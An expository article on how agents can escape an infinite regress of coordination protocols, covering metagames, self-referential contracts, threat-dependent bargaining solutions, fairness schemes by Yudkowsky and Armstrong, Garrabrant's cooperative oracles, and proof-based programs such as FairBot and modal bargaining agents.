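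The two assumptions about rankings are also artificial. They treat voters as having no shared interests or parties, so the figures could overstate or understate how often a real electorate would be stuck.

### Games that contain their own higher levels

Another approach is to look for a set of strategies so rich that going up a level adds nothing. The regress would still have infinitely many levels, but agents could deal with all of them at once.

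The game theorist Nigel Howard took an early step in this direction with his theory of metagames. *'General' Metagames* defines the metagame kG as the game that would exist if player k chose a strategy in G already knowing the other players' strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma about disk space, each user gets 2 if both share and 1 if neither does. At the first level, user 2 chooses one of four policies for responding to user 1: always share, always withhold, do the same as user 1, or do the opposite. Both users still withhold in the only equilibrium.

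At the second level, user 1 chooses a response to each of the four policies, which makes 16 strategies. One is to share if user 2's policy is to copy user 1, and otherwise to withhold. If user 2 adopts the copying policy, both share. User 1 would get only 1 by withholding, and user 2 would get at most 1 with any other policy, so mutual sharing is an equilibrium.

A third level would give user 2 more than four billion strategies. Howard claimed that levels beyond the number of players add no new equilibrium outcomes, so two levels are enough for two players. The two-player case is easy to check if the players don't randomise. By the second level, every outcome that gives each player at least what they can secure against a hostile opponent is an equilibrium. A third level doesn't change what either player can secure.

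This makes the hierarchy finite for practical purposes, but it doesn't determine which protocol the players adopt. A player who knows the others' strategies can always ignore them, so every equilibrium of the original game survives at every level. Both matches in the battle of the sexes are still equilibria, as is every efficient split in the demand game.

The levels also put one player above the other. A forum post, *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, notes that two strategies one level apart determine a pair of actions, but that the hierarchy doesn't naturally accommodate two players who are equals. The firms could dispute who gets the higher level, as they could dispute who speaks first. Another post, *My take on higher-order game theory*, suggests building agents of infinite order with domain theory, a branch of mathematics that handles self-referring functions. Its author hadn't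 worked out the details.

Economists met a similar problem in markets where sellers each design their own selling procedure. If two shops each promise to match the other's price, neither promise determines a price until the other does, but a modeller who bans such promises may miss ways in which real shops compete. In *A Revelation Principle for Competing Mechanisms* (1999), Epstein and Peters constructed a universal set of mechanisms in which any specific model of the feasible mechanisms can be embedded. An equilibrium of a specific model is robust if and only if it remains an equilibrium when sellers may use the whole universal set.

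Even a universal set depends on what the modeller counts as a mechanism. In work by Attar, designers can disclose information privately to participants. These disclosures can produce equilibrium outcomes that no game without private disclosures can, however rich the messages participants can send. They can also destroy equilibria that exist without them.

### Contracts that refer to each other

Contracts pose the problem of self-reference most directly. If firm 1's contract may depend in any way on firm 2's, and firm 2's on firm 1's, no set of contracts is large enough, because Cantor's theorem implies that there are always more ways to assign one of two actions to the members of a set than there are members. Celik and Peters explain in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* that several papers avoid an infinite regress by restricting the contracts that players may use.

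Peters and Szentes (2012), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, instead require each contract to be a text in a formal language. Gödel coding gives every such text its own whole number. A contract is then a rule, written in the language of arithmetic, that turns the numbers of the other players' contracts into an action. There are only as many of these rules as whole numbers, so every contract about contracts already has a number, and no higher level is needed.

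A contract can even refer to itself, although it can't simply quote its own number, since writing the number down would change the text and therefore the number. The standard trick uses a text with a blank:

1. Write a text D that reads: "Demand my share of the (8, 4) split if the other contract has the same number as the text you get by putting __ into the blank of text number __. Otherwise demand 12." The same number goes in both places.
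2. Find the number of D, and call it d.
3. Put d in both places. The contract now refers to the text you get by putting d into the blank of text number d. That text is the contract itself.

If both firms sign this contract, each copy's test identifies the other as identical, and the firms get 8 and 4. The contract works like the program that cooperates only with copies of itself, except that the contract's text explicitly refers to itself. Other designs use fixed points in what programs can prove, so the texts needn't match.

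When players know each other's payoffs, Peters and Szentes prove a folk theorem for contracts, like Tennenholtz's for programs, that allows a wide range of equilibrium outcomes. In the running example, contracts can support every efficient split. When players have private information, contracts support fewer outcomes than a central designer could.

The firms therefore no longer need an endless series of contracts about contracts, but they still have to sign the same contract. If they sign versions for different splits, both get 0, just as they would if they submitted different programs.

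## Fallback outcomes when no protocol is agreed

Firms that sign incompatible contracts get 0 each, even if neither accepts that result. This disagreement point takes effect whenever the firms fail to agree on a split, a rule and a way of choosing rules, so it ends any regress of meta-protocols. The regress argument assumed that agents get the gains from cooperation only if they follow the same protocol, and a good enough fallback makes that assumption false. But agents who know the fallback will bargain with it in mind, and may try to change it.

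### Worsening the fallback on purpose

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, let the players choose the fallback themselves. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe his model as a two-stage game. Each player first commits to a threat, the strategy it will follow if the talks fail. The two threats determine the disagreement point (d₁, d₂), and the Nash solution then divides the gains over that point.

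In the running example, the Nash solution gives each firm its fallback payoff plus half of whatever remains of the 12 units, so firm 1 gets

x = 6 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

unless this would leave firm 2 with more than its cap of 6. Suppose firm 1 can start a price war that would cost firm 2 4 units and firm 1 itself 1 unit. The fallback moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −4), and the split moves from (6, 6) to (7.5, 4.5). Firm 1 gains 1.5 units by making the fallback worse for both firms, and the price war never happens. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also rewards the threat, moving from (8, 4) to about (8.61, 3.39).

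Firm 2 can answer with a lawsuit that would cost firm 1 3 units and itself 1. The fallback is then (−4, −5) and the split is (6.5, 5.5). Only the difference between the fallback payoffs affects the split, and the firms want to move it in opposite directions. Nash showed that the threat game therefore has a single equilibrium payoff, unlike the demand game, where every efficient split is an equilibrium.

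The weak point is Nash's assumption that players have to carry out their threats. If the talks did fail, firm 1 would be better off without the price war, so firm 2 may not believe the threat. *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game* (Houba and Bolt, 1997) models the bargaining as a series of offers, with and without commitment. The results without commitment are different, and match the original ones only under additional assumptions.

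Abreu and Pearce rely on reputation instead. Their players interact in every period while they bargain, and can sign a binding contract at any time. Without further assumptions, any efficient division that gives both players enough can result. Abreu and Pearce then add a small chance that a player is a stubborn type who follows a fixed bargaining posture. Rational players imitate such types, and each waits for the other to concede. As that chance shrinks to zero, each player can secure almost its payoff from Nash's threat game by insisting on that payoff and carrying out Nash's threat while it waits.

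Unlike most remedies, this picks out a split even though nobody has agreed on a procedure. But it assumes that the two players are equally patient, that the possible stubborn types include one that makes Nash's demand, and that a court or something like it enforces the contract. Without enforceable contracts, a wide range of outcomes is possible again.

### Fallbacks that nobody chose out of spite

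The forum writer Diffractor objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that if agents get better deals when the other side's fallback is worse, they have a reason to invent ways of hurting each other. Under the formula above, an agent that acquires a free option which the other would pay $1,000 to avoid can demand $500 for not using it.

Diffractor suggests using a correlated equilibrium as the fallback, so that nobody gains by departing from their part. Firm 1 then couldn't name the price war, because starting it wouldn't be its best reply if the talks failed. The post doesn't specify which correlated equilibrium to use, and the battle of the sexes has several. If the fallback is to match on A, which gives (3, 1), the agents can't both gain by bargaining, so agent 1 gets its preferred outcome. The agents would therefore disagree about the fallback as much as about the protocol.

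A reader proposed that the agents bargain over the fallback too, and saw that this could go on forever. He hoped that the range of possible fallbacks would shrink at each level until further calculation was no longer worthwhile and one agent let the other choose. The regress would then end by itself, but nothing in the proposal guarantees that the range will shrink this way.

### Accepting a worse deal if the other side loses too

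A fallback can be a range of outcomes rather than a single point. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed a range of deals between the fair outcome and no deal. His example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. If both players cooperate in all four rounds, the total is (12, 12), and if both defect in all four, it is (8, 8).

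Suppose you think (12, 12) is fair, but the other player will cooperate in only three rounds, which gives you 9 and it 14. Accepting would give you 1 more than defecting throughout. Yudkowsky thinks you should refuse, because players who know you accept such deals will offer you nothing better.

Suppose the other player sincerely thinks (11, 13) is fair. (These numbers are illustrative, since in this game it could get at most 12.67 if you got 11.) Accepting its proposal would also reward skewed ideas of fairness. But you can safely accept (10, 11). The other player then gets 11 instead of the 12 it would have had by sharing your view, so insisting left it worse off. It can accept by the same reasoning, since you get 10 instead of the 11 it thought you were due. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair deal only if both sides do worse than they would under the deal you think fair.

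To apply it, each agent draws up a list that starts with its fair outcome and gets worse for both sides, such as (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). The agents settle on the best deal that both can accept, or on no deal if there is none. In the running example, each step again lowers the agent's own payoff by 2 and the other's by 1, so firm 1's list is (8, 4), (6, 3), (4, 2) and firm 2's is (6, 6), (5, 4), (4, 2). They settle on (4, 2), which is better than (0, 0) but wastes half of the 12 units.

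A commenter offered a version for cases in which the only possible answers are yes and no. You accept (11, 13) with probability 80 per cent, so that the other player expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as it would get from the deal you consider fair. You expect 10.4. Similarly, firm 2 could accept a demand for (8, 4) with probability 75 per cent. Firm 1 would then expect 6, so it would gain nothing from the demand, and firm 2 would expect 3.

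### Armstrong's rule

In a reply to Yudkowsky, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each side what the other thinks it is due. Firm 2 thinks firm 1 is due 6, and firm 1 thinks firm 2 is due 4, so the result is (6, 4). This wastes 2 units, the amount by which the firms' claims of 8 and 6 exceed 12. Armstrong argued that no scheme can do better for either side if neither may get more than the other thinks it is due.

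Another commenter pointed out that this is Yudkowsky's scheme with the penalty set to zero. To see what the penalty does, suppose that for each unit a firm accepts below its own fair share, it requires the other to end up k units below what it thinks the other is due. If both firms use the same k, each gets 2/(1 − k) less than it claimed:

| Penalty k | Outcome | Units wasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
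| 0 (Armstrong) | (6, 4) | 2 |
| 0.1 | (5.78, 3.78) | 2.44 |
| 0.5 | (4, 2) | 6 |
| above 2/3 | no deal | 12 |

With these figures Armstrong's rule looks clearly better. A commenter in the thread objected that it gives firm 1 no reason to be moderate. Firm 1 gets 6 whatever it claims, so it could say that fairness requires (12, 0) and leave firm 2 with nothing. The commenter imagined "pirates", agents who choose whatever is worst for the other side when their own payoff is the same either way. A tiny penalty deters them. If k is 0.1 and firm 1 raises its claim from 8 to 10, firm 1 loses 0.22 and firm 2 loses 2.22, so a pirate prefers to stay at 8. The commenter expected the penalty to shrink towards zero between agents who can read and trust each other's decision procedures.

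Yudkowsky had a different reason for wanting a real penalty, which is that some agents can be pushed around. Suppose a fraction e of the firms in firm 2's position accept whatever firm 1 calls fair, and the rest hold to the Nash solution. When firm 1 raises its claim by one unit, it gains 1 from each firm that gives in and loses k/(1 − k) with each of the others. The higher claim pays if

e > k.

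Under Armstrong's rule, k is 0, so a single pushover in the population gives every firm a reason to exaggerate. When two exaggerators meet, they destroy much of the value.

Another commenter worried about open threats. Under Armstrong's rule, firm 1 loses nothing by changing its idea of fairness, so it can announce that it will move to (12, 0) unless firm 2 gives way. One reply was that every scheme has this weakness, even random dictatorship, where a player can threaten to be a worse dictator unless the other makes concessions. Another was that nobody has a reason to blackmail an agent known to ignore blackmail, so such an agent can safely use a zero penalty. The second reply works for agents who can inspect each other, but firms that can't will find it hard to prove that they ignore threats.

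A penalty also doesn't determine which solution the firms will use. If k is 0.5 and firm 2 is certain to hold to the Nash solution, firm 1 gets 4 by claiming 8 and 6 by claiming 6, so it should claim 6. Likewise, firm 2 should accept 4 if firm 1 is certain to hold to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both (8, 4) and (6, 6) are still equilibria, and the penalty only reduces the firms' losses when they fail to coordinate on one of them.

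### Garrabrant's theorem

Lists of acceptable deals might fail to overlap, especially with many players. Scott Garrabrant (2017), in *Cooperative Oracles*, found a condition under which they always do. Each player i chooses a probability distribution rᵢ over its actions, and together these make up an outcome r. Player i also has a fair set Fᵢ, the outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. (It may be quite happy to exploit others.)

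The condition is that some rule fᵢ produces the fair set. For every outcome r, the rule gives a set fᵢ(r) of choices for player i, and

Fᵢ = {r : rᵢ is in fᵢ(r)}.

An outcome is fair to player i if the rule allows player i to keep its current choice. The set fᵢ(r) of choices allowed at outcome r must never be empty, and it must contain every mixture of its members. The rule must also be continuous in the sense that if a sequence of outcomes approaches r, and choices allowed at those outcomes approach some choice, then that choice is allowed at r.

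The proof combines the players' rules into one rule that assigns a set of outcomes to each outcome. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies to rules of this kind, so some outcome r belongs to the set assigned to it. Each player's choice in r is then one that its own rule allows, so r lies in all the fair sets. Continuity also ensures that the overlap F of these sets contains its limit points, so some outcome in F is best for player 1. The proof keeps all the outcomes that tie for best, narrows them to those that are best for player 2, and continues through the players. Any outcome left at the end is Pareto-efficient within F, and the players adopt such an outcome.

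In the demand game, suppose firm 1 feels exploited if firm 2 gets more than 4, and firm 2 feels exploited if firm 1 gets more than 6. Both rules meet the condition, because each firm can keep the other's payoff within the limit through its own demand. The best outcome in which neither firm feels exploited is (6, 4), as under Armstrong's rule. A firm that felt exploited whenever it got less than 8 would break the condition, since no demand can guarantee it 8 against a firm that asks for 6.

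Garrabrant works through three prisoner's dilemmas. Player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q. The payoffs are U₁ = 2q − p and U₂ = 2p − q, so cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2.

In his opening example, each player feels exploited if the other gets more, so player 1 requires p ≤ q and player 2 requires q ≤ p. The rule f₁(r) = min(p, q) produces player 1's fair set because it leaves p unchanged exactly when p ≤ q. The two players' fair sets overlap on the line p = q, where the best point is full cooperation, with a payoff of 1 each.

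Next, each player thinks it should cooperate only 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. For each unit it falls short of 1.1, it wants the other to fall 0.1 short of 0.8. Player 1's condition is 0.8 − U₂ ≥ 0.1(1.1 − U₁), which simplifies to

p ≤ (40q + 23)/70.

Player 2's condition is the same with p and q swapped. The best point in the overlap is p = q = 23/30, so each player gets about 0.77. Under Armstrong's rule each would get 0.8. Garrabrant warns that other numbers could break the condition, and raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1 does so. Player 1 would then need p to be at most q − 0.1, which is impossible if q is 0. Two such players would each insist on cooperating less than the other, so their fair sets would not overlap.

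In the last example, player 1 again refuses to cooperate more than player 2, but player 2 always cooperates and considers that fair. So q is 1 and p can be anything. The payoffs range from (2, −1) if player 1 always defects to (1, 1) if it always cooperates. All of these outcomes are efficient, so the procedure picks one arbitrarily.

A reader suggested repeating the procedure on the remaining efficient outcomes, using the same ideas of fairness, until nothing changed. The reply was that the theorem requires that each player can block outcomes through its own choice of action, and players lose that ability once only the efficient outcomes are left. Garrabrant's procedure thus guarantees that mutually acceptable outcomes exist, but the players may still need another way to choose among them.

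Whether an outcome is efficient also depends on who counts as a player. A follow-up in the *Cooperative Oracles* series adds a third player to the opening example, with no actions and a payoff of −U₁ − U₂. Any change that helps the original players hurts the third, so every outcome is Pareto-efficient, and every point on the line p = q passes the test, including mutual defection. The follow-up changes the definitions to handle such players.

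### What the agents still have to share

A graded fallback requires less agreement than a protocol does. The firms don't need the same idea of fairness or the same penalty, and each can draw up its list without the other's permission. They do need a way to find the best deal on both lists, but that is easier to agree on than how to split the gains. Under Armstrong's rule, the deals that both firms accept give firm 1 at most 6 and firm 2 at most 4, so (6, 4) is the best of them for both firms. Their interests conflict only over what to put on the lists. Programs that reason about each other's code can carry out this kind of search.

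Partial agreement also helps under Armstrong's rule, unlike in the demand game. If the firms' claims add up to 12.1, they get nothing in the demand game but lose only 0.1 under Armstrong's rule.

The firms must still be able to tell what each deal is worth to the other. If firm 1 convinced firm 2 that the (8, 4) split was worth only 6 to firm 1, firm 2 would accept it, believing that firm 1 was getting no more than its fair share. They also need similar ideas of what happens without a deal. Yudkowsky measures gains from the Nash equilibrium of the game and refuses to reward blackmail, whereas a firm that accepts Nash's treatment of threats would measure them from the price war it threatens. Yudkowsky adds that an agent has to allow for the other side's alternatives. If a buyer insists on an unfairly low price for paperclips, you might agree to it but sell only half as many. The buyer loses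 nothing if the shop next door makes the same offer, because they can then buy the full number from the two shops for less than the fair price.

An outside body can sometimes supply the fallback. Network standards, for example, name an option that every device must support. Otherwise the firms are left with the waste, and at (6, 4) both can see 2 units that nobody has taken. One commenter suggested promising such leftovers to a third party, who would have no reason to return them, though this fails if everyone involved has to be part of the deal. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in 2026, looks for ways to reduce the losses that don't require a shared idea of a fair deal. Always dividing the leftovers equally would undo the deterrent against larger claims, because (6, 4) would become (7, 5) and firm 1 could raise its payoff to 7.5 by claiming 9 instead of 8.

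## Programs that agree by proof

Each firm's program should settle for (6, 4) only if the other firm's program will too. If each had to find out what the other would do before choosing, neither could choose. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that two programs can avoid this deadlock if each looks for a proof about the other's behaviour.

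### Provability and Löb's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check proofs. The usual choice here is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. With Gödel coding, PA can express statements about programs and about its own proofs. Write □φ, read "box φ", for the statement that PA has a proof of φ. The box obeys three rules, and PA can prove the second and third itself:

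1. If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ, because checking a proof is only a calculation.
2. If □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ, because the two proofs can be joined.
3. If □φ, then □□φ.

The statement □φ → φ means that if PA proves φ, then φ is true. One might expect PA to prove this for every φ. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it does so only when it can prove φ anyway:

if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

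The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, built much like the contract that refers to its own number. Let ψ be a sentence equivalent to "□ψ → φ". If PA proves ψ, it proves both □ψ → φ and □ψ, and therefore φ. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → □φ. By assumption it also proves □φ → φ, so it proves □ψ → φ. This is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ, then □ψ, and then φ.

If φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA is consistent, it can't prove this claim.

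### Two programs that wait for each other

Barasz and colleagues call their basic program FairBot. In the disk-space version of the prisoner's dilemma, it shares if PA proves that the other program shares with it, and otherwise withholds. Let S₁ mean that program 1 shares and S₂ that program 2 shares. If both are FairBots, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose PA has a proof that both share, so □(S₁ and S₂).
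2. That proof contains a proof of each half, so □S₁ and □S₂.
3. Program 1 finds the proof of S₂ and shares. Program 2 finds the proof of S₁ and shares.
4. PA can follow steps 1 to 3, so it proves □(S₁ and S₂) → (S₁ and S₂).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that both share.

The programs find this proof, and both share. Vladimir Slepnev first proved the result in an unpublished draft.

The kind of proof each program looks for rules out mutual withholding, which looks just as consistent as mutual sharing. Suppose each program instead shares unless it finds a proof that the other withholds. The same five steps, with "withholds" in place of "shares", then show that both withhold.

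*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the argument for mutual sharing and then checks that neither player gains by switching programs. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never shares with a program that withholds from it, so no program gets more than 2 against it.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if their source code differs or is written in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot whose axioms include the inconsistency of PA even cooperates with one whose axioms include its consistency.

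FairBot also shares with programs that share with everyone, although it could get 3 by withholding from them. Another program, PrudentBot, avoids this by requiring a second proof, that its opponent would withhold from a program that always withholds. It shares with copies of itself and with FairBot. PrudentBot looks for the second proof in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

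### Limited time and shorter proofs

These programs search through infinitely many proofs, which no computer can do. A real program has to stop at some limit, such as proofs of k characters, and this seems to bring the regress back. To predict program 2, program 1 would apparently have to work through program 2's entire search, and a proof describing that search would be far longer than k characters.

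Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with such limits. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k both share". Suppose PA proves, for all large k, that if p(k) has a proof within the limit, then p(k) is true. If the limit grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of k, PA proves p(k) for all large k. The proof covers every large k at once, without tracing any program's search, and then substitutes the particular number, which takes only about log k characters to write. As k grows, the limit outgrows the length of the proof, so the programs find it before their search ends.

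Critch extended the result to programs he calls G-fair, which have a higher limit on proof length against opponents with longer source code. Any two of them cooperate if their limits are large enough.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* offers a shorter route for groups, with proofs about a third as long. Let x mean that everyone in the group cooperates. Each member cooperates if it finds a proof of □x → x, that is, a proof that the group's cooperation would follow from its being provable. The method relies on a lemma by James Payor:

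if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

Its proof needs no self-referring sentence. If x is true, so is □x → x. So □x implies □(□x → x), which by assumption implies x. This proves □x → x in PA, so PA also proves □(□x → x), and therefore x. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) finds the lemma easier to explain in ordinary words than Löb's theorem.

Computers have since checked this kind of argument. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that Duclaux and colleagues formalised proof-based cooperation in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and built a pipeline that writes cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a bounded FairBot called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and states that two copies of it form a program equilibrium.

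Barasz and colleagues were cautious about applications. They thought the setting was artificial because it required a reliable exchange of source code and because even the bounded programs might need long computations.

### Programs that simulate each other

A program could instead simulate the other program and respond to its move. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* studies programs that avoid this by skipping the simulation with a small probability ε and choosing a move directly. If ε is 0.05, the chain of simulations is 20 programs long on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, the last program in the chain shares, each of the others copies the move it simulated, and both players end up sharing. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) notes Oesterheld's argument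 that this takes less computation than searching for proofs.

In the battle of the sexes, the last program in the chain has to choose a protocol. Suppose agent 1's program plays A when it doesn't simulate, agent 2's plays B, and otherwise each copies the action it simulates. Either program can come last, so each agent plays A about half the time. The two chains are independent, so the agents match about half the time and average about 1 each, which is what an agent gets by conceding.

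### The same protocols in a different order

FairBot looks for only one outcome. Barasz and colleagues list games with several good outcomes as an open problem, since programs like FairBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining game without determining which outcome the players reach.

Suppose the agents in the battle of the sexes may also do nothing, which gives both 0. Agent 1 submits a program X with these instructions:

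1. If PA proves that the other program plays A, play A.
2. Otherwise, if PA proves that the other program plays B, play B.
3. Otherwise, do nothing.

If agent 2's program Y has the same instructions, X plays A exactly when PA proves that Y does, and vice versa. Löb's theorem then implies that both programs play A, just as it implied that two FairBots share.

Now suppose Y looks for B first and A second. Logicians can work out the result using a chain of possible worlds, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. In each world, □φ is true if φ is true in every lower-numbered world. PA proves a statement about the programs if it is true in every world, and the programs actually do whatever they do in all sufficiently high worlds. World 0 has no worlds below it, so every □φ is true there, even □(0 = 1). World 0 represents the possibility, which PA can't rule out, that PA is inconsistent and so proves everything.

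| World | X looks for A first | Y looks for B first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | plays A, because every search succeeds | plays B, because every search succeeds |
| 1 | plays B, because Y plays B in world 0 | plays A, because X plays A in world 0 |
| 2 | does nothing, because Y plays B in world 0 and A in world 1 | does nothing, because X plays A in world 0 and B in world 1 |
| 3 and above | does nothing | does nothing |

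Both agents get 0, although each program would have accepted either protocol and could read the other program in full. Payor's method gives the same result if each program checks the two protocols in the opposite order.

The payoffs are (3, 1) if both programs look for A first, (1, 3) if both look for B first, and 0 each if their orders differ. Choosing a search order is therefore another battle of the sexes, and the proofs work only for agents who already share an order.

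World 0 also makes the second instruction useless. X always plays A there, so PA can never prove that X plays B. Even if agent 2's program plays B whenever PA proves that X does, both programs do nothing. They would both play B if they searched for proofs of B in PA+1, which excludes world 0. But then agent 2 gets the outcome it prefers by accepting only B. A program that accepts several deals in turn lets an opponent that accepts only one of them choose the outcome.

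### Modal bargaining agents

In 2015 Patrick LaVictoire, one of Barasz's co-authors, designed programs that accept several deals without rewarding stubbornness. He started from Yudkowsky's scheme in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, but set the penalty to zero for simplicity, as in Armstrong's rule. The programs go down a shared list of deals and look for a proof of the first deal in PA, the second in PA+1, the third in PA+2 and so on, skipping any they find unacceptable.

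In the running example, suppose each firm's program names a complete deal, and the firms get it only if the names match. The shared list is (8, 4), (6, 6), (6, 4). Firm 1 favours the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and skips (6, 6), which gives firm 2 more than 4. Firm 2 favours the Nash solution and skips (8, 4). A search in PA+n ignores the worlds below n, which gives:

| World | Firm 1's program names | Firm 2's program names |
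| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (8, 4) | (6, 6) |
| 1 | (6, 4) | (6, 6) |
| 2 and above | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |

The firms get (6, 4), as under Armstrong's rule. In general, the list has to start with the deals furthest from the disagreement point and work inward, with distance measured as the number of steps along both axes of a grid of possible payoffs. The best deal that both accept is then the only acceptable one at its distance or further out, so the programs find it before any worse one.

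The programs have to name complete deals because firm 2 demands 4 in both (8, 4) and (6, 4), so its demand alone doesn't show which deal it means. Both programs also need to use the same list. If firm 1's list left out (6, 6), its program would look for (6, 4) in PA+1 while firm 2's looked for it in PA+2. Working through the worlds shows that both would then do nothing, although both accept (6, 4).

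A commenter replaced the grid with a shared list of possible products of the two agents' payoffs, from highest to lowest. Each program outputs the payoff it wants, and both agents get 0 if the two payoffs aren't jointly feasible. Each agent also has a fairness curve, which gives the most it will let the other have for each payoff of its own. For each product in turn, a program finds the deal on its curve whose payoffs multiply to that product. It claims its own share of the deal if it can prove that the other will claim no more than the other's share and that the pair of payoffs is feasible.

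LaVictoire tested the proposal on a feasible set with corners (0, 0), (2, 3) and (3, 2), where agent 1 thinks (3, 2) is fair and agent 2 thinks (2, 3) is. The products are 6, 4 and 0. Both agents' curves pass through (2, 2), which has product 4. The programs first try multiples of their fair shares, in case both agents are generous, and then work down the list:

| Theory | What each program tries to claim | Result |
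| --- | --- | --- |
| PA+1 | 9, three times its fair share | Not feasible |
| PA+2 | 4.5, one and a half times its fair share | Not feasible |
| PA+3 | 3, its fair share | Fails, because the other would have to claim 2 and is trying to claim 3 |
| PA+4 | 3, its share at product 6 | Fails for the same reason |
| PA+5 | 2, its share at product 4 | Succeeds by Löb's theorem |

At PA+5, each program claims 2 if it can prove that the other claims at most 2. This is the same circular condition as FairBot's, so the agents get (2, 2). LaVictoire first calculated (3/2, 3/2) because he misread the multiples, but he accepted the proposal after the commenter went through these steps.

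The multiples matter if each agent thinks the other deserves more. Suppose firm 1 favoured (6, 6) and firm 2 favoured (8, 4). Both would accept every split between those two, and with a plain list they would care which split came first. With the multiples, firm 1 thinks it is due 6 and firm 2 thinks it is due 4, and the programs scale both up by about 1.2 to reach roughly (7.2, 4.8), so nothing is wasted.

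A coarser list is quicker to search but wastes more. In the running example, where each firm again favours its own solution, a list that includes the product 24 leads to (6, 4). If the list went straight from 32 to 20, firm 1's curve would give (5, 4) and firm 2's would give (6, 3.33). Each firm would get the smaller of its two numbers, so the result would be (5, 3.33).

### Whether the shared list is already an agreement

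The commenter then suggested a simpler approach in which the agents would tell each other their fairness curves beforehand. Each program could then calculate the best deal that everyone considers fair and claim its share if PA proved the outcome fair. LaVictoire wanted the scheme to work with as little prior coordination as possible. The commenter asked what harm more coordination could do, since the agents had already agreed on a protocol with a particular list of products and on a shared source of randomness.

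LaVictoire answered that the real goal was for all prior coordination to come from the environment, independently of the particular agents, so that the agents would only have to make deductions about each other. Two FairBots written in different languages meet this standard. He was willing to suppose that in a simple environment, a natural ordering of the payoffs or a natural set of products could be conspicuous enough for agents to find separately. He did not extend this to the shapes of each other's fairness curves, because learning them seemed to require an infinite exchange of information that no environment could supply. He counted shared random bits as part of the environment.

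This is close to Lewis's answer to the regress, which relies on salience instead of an agreement. Critics of salience could object that the agents may not find the same things natural. The commenter had proposed evenly spaced products, so the agents need to share only the largest product and the number of steps. They can work out the largest feasible product from the game (36 in the running example), but the game doesn't determine the number of steps. If the firms chose different numbers, their programs would look for different deals in the same theory.

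But choosing the number of steps is a much milder problem than choosing a split. Both firms prefer a list that leads to (6, 4) over one on which their programs fail to meet, so their problem is closer to that of drivers choosing a side of the road than to the battle of the sexes. The firms still disagree about what is fair, and they lose 2 units as a result.

Others in the discussion tried to do without a shared list. One suggested that, in each successive theory, each program draw an ordering at random from its own collection of possible orderings and try to prove agreement on it. If each collection had 10 orderings and 2 were in both, each try would have a 2 per cent chance of matching. The chance of failing would be about 13 per cent after 100 tries and 0.2 per cent after 300. The same person pointed out that random draws aren't enough, because the agents also need a shared way of interpreting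 them.

LaVictoire later proposed drawing the deals at random. Each program gets a long pseudorandom list of deals it accepts, in which deals better for its own agent are exponentially more likely. At step n it looks in PA+n for a proof that if it plays its part in the nth deal, the other program will play its part too. The deal most likely to appear at the same step in both lists is the best one that both programs accept, (6, 4) in the running example, so they will probably settle near it. The programs no longer need a shared ordering, but they still have to count steps in the same way, use the same sequence of theories and show by their actions which deal they mean.

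### Modal agents in other games

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a class that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents, whose actions depend only on what can be proved about how the other program plays against them and against some simpler programs. Any two modal agents have exactly one outcome when they play each other, and a computer can find it in finite time with the chain of worlds. Because the submitted programs determine the outcome, the agents have nothing to negotiate after submitting them.

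The players still have to choose the programs, and there is no best one. If two modal agents ever behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

Some games have no equilibrium in modal agents, even if the players pick their programs at random. One is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. A modal agent's action stops changing at some point along the chain of worlds, so a program can beat any finite number of modal agents by responding, in each world, to what its opponent did in the world below. Because the programs can be listed one after another, any random choice puts nearly all its probability on finitely many of them, and the other player can win almost every time. An equilibrium does exist if the programs themselves may randomise.

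Proofs don't stabilise coalitions either. Suppose three pirates each propose a division of ten coins, and a division takes effect if two of them propose it. Whatever division they plan, some pair can do better by agreeing to split the third pirate's share. This is still true if the pirates submit modal agents.

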